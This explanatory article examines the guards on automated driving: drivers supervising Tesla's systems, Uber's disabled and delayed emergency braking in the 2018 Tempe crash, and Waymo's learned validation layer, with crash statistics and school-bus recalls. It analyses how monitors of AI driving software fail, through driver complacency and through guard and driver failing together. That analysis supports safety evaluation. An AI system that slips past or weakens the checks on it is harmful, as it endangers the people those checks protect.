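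Carmakers must also treat a system as "engaged" and report the crash if it was active at any time in the 30 seconds before, so some drivers may already have taken over. The reports therefore show that people die in crashes involving these systems, but not how often the network was at fault.

Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. At the 2025 US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, four deaths correspond to about 364 million miles. If Tesla drivers drove more than that with the systems on in July, and each fatal crash killed one person, the death rate was below the average. This comparison would still favor Tesla, because the national figure includes motorcycles and drunk drivers. It would also measure the safety of the network and its driver together, not the network alone.

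### How well a person does the guard's job

A supervising driver acts as the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Drivers understand unusual scenes, and their judgement doesn't depend on the car's software. But fog and low sun affect both the driver's eyes and the car's cameras, so the two aren't fully independent.

Reaction time is a more general problem. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to resume control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. People took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that required looking away.

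In many of these experiments, the car told the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver may get no such request and would then have to notice the car's mistake before taking over.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a stationary lorry. A system that brakes comfortably, at 3 m/s², would start about 67 metres away. Until then, a driver who trusts the system has no particular reason to act. If the car fails to brake at that point and the driver takes 2.7 seconds to respond, it travels another 54 metres. Even if it then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 14 metres per second. Only a driver who responds within about 2.1 seconds can stop in time.

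Supervising driver assistance adds a delay that unassisted driving doesn't have, because the driver waits to see whether the car will brake. The more smoothly the system usually drives, the more natural it is to wait.

People also look away more when a system is driving. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on motorways. Drivers looked at the road less while Autopilot was on than after they took over, and looked more at the centre screen or downwards. Tesla has relaxed some of its demands on drivers. In December 2025 Musk said that FSD version 14.2.1 allowed drivers to text in some traffic conditions, although most US states prohibit texting at the wheel.

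Crash data support the same conclusion. NHTSA analysed 467 crashes in detail in its investigation of Autopilot, which closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These crashes are missed interventions by the human guard, but they don't give a miss rate because nobody counted the times when drivers stepped in and prevented a crash.

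In another 111 of those crashes, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, for instance by nudging the wheel. Mercedes's cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's path while the system stays on, is a plausible answer to this problem. According to Gizmodo, Mercedes also argues that this keeps drivers more alert than other systems do. That argument isn't a measurement, but it would be easy to test by comparing how long drivers look away and how quickly they respond with each kind of steering.

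### Why fewer errors can make supervision harder

As with any guard, the accident rate depends on the network's error rate and the share of errors that the driver misses. Improving the network lowers its error rate but can raise the share that the driver misses.

Suppose an early version of the network makes one error every 10 hours. Its drivers stay tense and miss only one error in 1,000, so there is one accident every 10,000 hours. A later version makes one error every 1,000 hours, or 100 times fewer. If its drivers relax and miss one error in 20, there is one accident every 20,000 hours, so the car is only twice as safe. If they miss more than one in 10, the car has more accidents than it did with the early version.

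These numbers are invented, but psychologists have measured the effect in other tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Driving differs from this task in many ways, so these percentages don't apply directly to cars.

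Drivers also get little chance to learn what the network's errors look like. Someone who uses the later version for 300 hours a year has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous error in that time, so the system would appear to make none. A software update could then introduce a kind of mistake that the driver has never seen.

Companies take more precautions in their own tests. Nvidia's safety report says that a highly trained safety driver always watches the car during road tests, while a second person checks what the software has detected. Customers have neither that training nor a second person to help, so results from a company's test fleet can't show how safe the same software would be when a customer supervises it.

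Level 2 systems aren't necessarily more dangerous than unassisted driving, and the network may prevent many crashes that a tired or distracted driver would have caused. But engineers can't assume that drivers will catch 99 per cent of its errors just because the manufacturer tells them in the manual to watch the road. They would have to measure how often ordinary customers miss errors, and measure again as the network improves.

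### Tesla without a driver

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. On 3 September 2026 it put its first Cybercabs into commercial service there. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), so a passenger can't take over.

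The car's own software therefore has to detect trouble and bring the car to a safe stop. Tesla has also recruited remote operators for the service. They can help a car that has stopped and can't continue on its own, but they would struggle to prevent a crash. If the video reaches the operator half a second late, a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 7.5 metres ahead of where the operator sees it, and the operator still needs time to react. Tesla hasn't published enough about its safe-stop function for outsiders to judge whether it is independent of the driving network.

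NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on the day the service began. Tesla certified the car itself, and the agency wants to know how far that certification relied on Tesla's own decision that some federal safety standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. Those standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so even a fully satisfactory result would provide little evidence of how well the car drives.

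NHTSA is also considering whether to grant a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs speed past schools. The agency's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four reported incidents and no crashes. If the allegation is true, a fairly simple guard could help, because a speed limit is already a written, numerical rule. The guard would still have to know when the school zone is active, which may depend on the time of day or on a flashing sign that a camera has to read.

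## Robotaxis: Uber's disabled emergency brake and Waymo's validation layer

A robotaxi has no driver to intervene, so its maker has to decide which automatic protections can replace one. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the company switched off one such protection and limited another. Waymo now uses a second AI system to check every path proposed for its driverless cars.

### Six seconds in Tempe

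At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A modified Volvo XC90 was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

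| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
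| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so it began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and a few successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could have predicted her crossing only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

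Uber's system had separate stages for detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion, so an end-to-end controller did not cause this crash. Some of the classifiers may have been learned, but engineers had chosen the rules that discarded the pedestrian's positions and delayed the braking.

### Four protections

The first protection was the software's ordinary planning, which failed because it predicted the wrong path. The second was emergency braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

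Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, although that doesn't mean the Uber car had braked needlessly.

The delay was not the only problem. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so it could have stopped in

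19.3²/(2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

if the brakes had responded instantly. Under Uber's limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full strength and the car needs about 41 metres to stop. It had already left the recoverable states about a second earlier. Even with no delay, braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour, from the actual 39.

Uber's software also used maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hitting someone at a lower speed is much less likely to kill them.

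The third protection was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB reports that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Uber limited its own system for a different reason, the fear of needless braking.

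Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the top speed for Volvo's pedestrian detection. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, and the main difference is that Volvo's would have braked hard.

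The operator was the last protection. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after it.

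The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber relied on the operator to act in emergencies when its software would not brake hard, but she had come to rely on the software after many uneventful trips.

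Uber later enabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, which shows that the conflicts between the two systems could be resolved. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

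### A second AI to check the first

In August 2026, Waymo said it had replaced many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with a few large ones. But it rejects a pure end-to-end network that turns pixels into steering commands, because people would find it hard to understand how such a network makes decisions. It has therefore added what it calls an independent validation layer, a choice it describes as "non-negotiable" for safely expanding Level 4 driving.

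Waymo's validation layer is a separate AI-based system on the car that acts as a guard, checking every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Another AI system, the Waymo Critic, searches road and simulation data for bad driving so that engineers can correct it by improving the software.

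A guard can check some physical limits with a short formula, as in the example of the car and the stationary lorry. Traffic laws are harder to check. To enforce the rule about stopping for a school bus, a guard has to recognise the bus, tell flashing lights from reflected sunlight and notice when the stop arm folds away, which no short program can do from camera images.

Jackson and colleagues, who proposed certified control, argued that a conventional monitor for a car can't be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive all at once. That is the best argument for a learned guard. Waymo seems to have given up some verifiability for a guard that can judge complicated scenes. Nvidia instead pairs its network with a conventional safety stack.

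The disadvantage is that a learned guard is as hard to certify as the network it monitors.

A learned guard can be useful without being nearly perfect, as long as it rarely fails at the same moment as the driving system. If both learned from the same recordings, and those recordings contain few closed motorway lanes, the driving system may plan a path into one and the guard may approve it. They could also fail together if they share a camera, a map or a perception model. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but its brief description doesn't specify what data, sensors or computers the layer shares with the driving system, or what the car does when the layer rejects a plan.

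Engineers can limit the harm from a learned guard's mistakes by requiring every trajectory to pass both a simple physical check and a learned one. A mistake by the learned check could then cause a needless stop, but could never let through a path that the simple check had rejected. Waymo's description fits this design, but it fits equally well with a learned model that applies the physical limits itself, which would be much harder to verify.

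### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. Published in 2025, it covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent less common than for human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* also lists 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

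Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals are approximate and are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
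|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The human rate comes from police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the same counties. The researchers adjusted it for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a Waymo car moving or stopped in traffic, whoever was at fault.

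The researchers assumed that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raised the human rate accordingly. That adjustment is open to question, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The choice of city matters more. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, compared with human rates of 6.71 and 2.49. The reduction was 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ.

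The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, so missing a few would change it. Waymo relies on police reports to identify these crashes, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Five additional serious crashes would reduce the improvement from 95 to about 86 per cent.

These results cover only surface streets, because Waymo hasn't driven enough on freeways for a comparison. They also combine many versions of the software, although recent versions count for more because the fleet has grown. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

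Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. Compared with recent human-driven cars, many of which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

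Compared with human drivers, Waymo has reduced rear-end crashes less than most other types. Its cars were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers, and these 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A rear-end crash can happen because the Waymo car brakes needlessly or because a careless driver hits it after it has stopped properly, and the totals don't separate the two.

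### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. At the 2025 US average, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even no deaths over this distance would be a borderline result in the test that Kalra and Paddock described for RAND, and a single death would mean failing it.

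A fleet much safer than human drivers could demonstrate this within a few years, even against this rough national benchmark. Suppose Waymo's death rate is one fifth of the national average. Over about 730 million miles, human drivers would cause eight deaths on average, and Waymo 1.6. Three deaths or fewer would show with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate was below the national average, and Waymo would have a 92 per cent chance of that result. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, it would reach 730 million in late 2028.

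Until then, the case that Waymo prevents deaths relies on indirect evidence, the best of which is its low rate of serious injuries. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

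### School buses and closed lanes

US drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and past the extended stop arm while students were getting off nearby. By late November a school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, according to an email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving when pupils were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

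Waymo recalled the software in December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off before the bus's lights went out or its stop arm folded away. Waymo's explanation of the fault mentions features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles. A rule for clearing the way may conflict with a rule for staying stopped.

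Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November. But most of the incidents NHTSA has identified happened after that date, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

In one of the later incidents, a human check made the car less safe. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop, correctly, for a bus loading children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus.

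*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that none of the Austin incidents known by late January involved a collision, and that Waymo's safety chief said, perhaps correctly, that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In a separate case that month, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, which is investigating, says Waymo reported minor injuries.

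In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the two recalls Waymo then issued. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other covers how cars respond to police and others directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of an officer. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

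Counting violations would reveal errors like these much sooner than crash statistics. If one illegal pass in 10,000 hits a child, a fleet could pass 1,000 buses illegally and still have a 90 per cent chance of hitting nobody. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in shared software can also repeat across the whole fleet.

Other failures don't cause crashes. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo car that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car. A guard that always stops the car when there is doubt would make such cases more common.

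The school-bus incidents could also show how well a layer that checks traffic laws works, but Waymo hasn't said which cars had the layer, or since when. If it was running in those cars, it failed to stop them from breaking a well-known law. It might have lacked the rule, misread the bus in the same way as the driving system, or accepted the remote assistant's answer. If Waymo added the layer later, the incidents aren't evidence of its performance.

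### How much the layer contributes

Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and the crash rates for human drivers that it uses as a comparison. It doesn't publish how often the validation layer rejects a plan, how many of those rejections are unnecessary, or how many crashes they prevent.

Nobody can work out these numbers from the crash rate. Suppose the cars have one crash per million miles that a better plan would have avoided. The driving system might make a dangerous plan every 10,000 miles, with the layer catching 99 per cent of them, or one every million miles, with the layer catching none. The crash rate would be the same in both cases, even though the layer would prevent 99 crashes per million miles in the first and none in the second.

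This matters to a regulator deciding whether another company's network would be safe with a similar layer, and to anyone judging an update that changes the driving system but not its guard. It hardly affects passengers today, because they ride in the complete system.

Waymo could settle much of the question with data it probably has. It could report how many plans the layer rejects per million miles, then replay each rejected plan in simulation to see whether it would have led to a crash. The replays that end in a crash would give an estimate of how many crashes the layer prevents, and the rest would give its rate of false interventions. To find missed interventions, engineers would also have to examine the plans the layer approved before crashes, near misses and illegal manoeuvres such as passing a stopped school bus.
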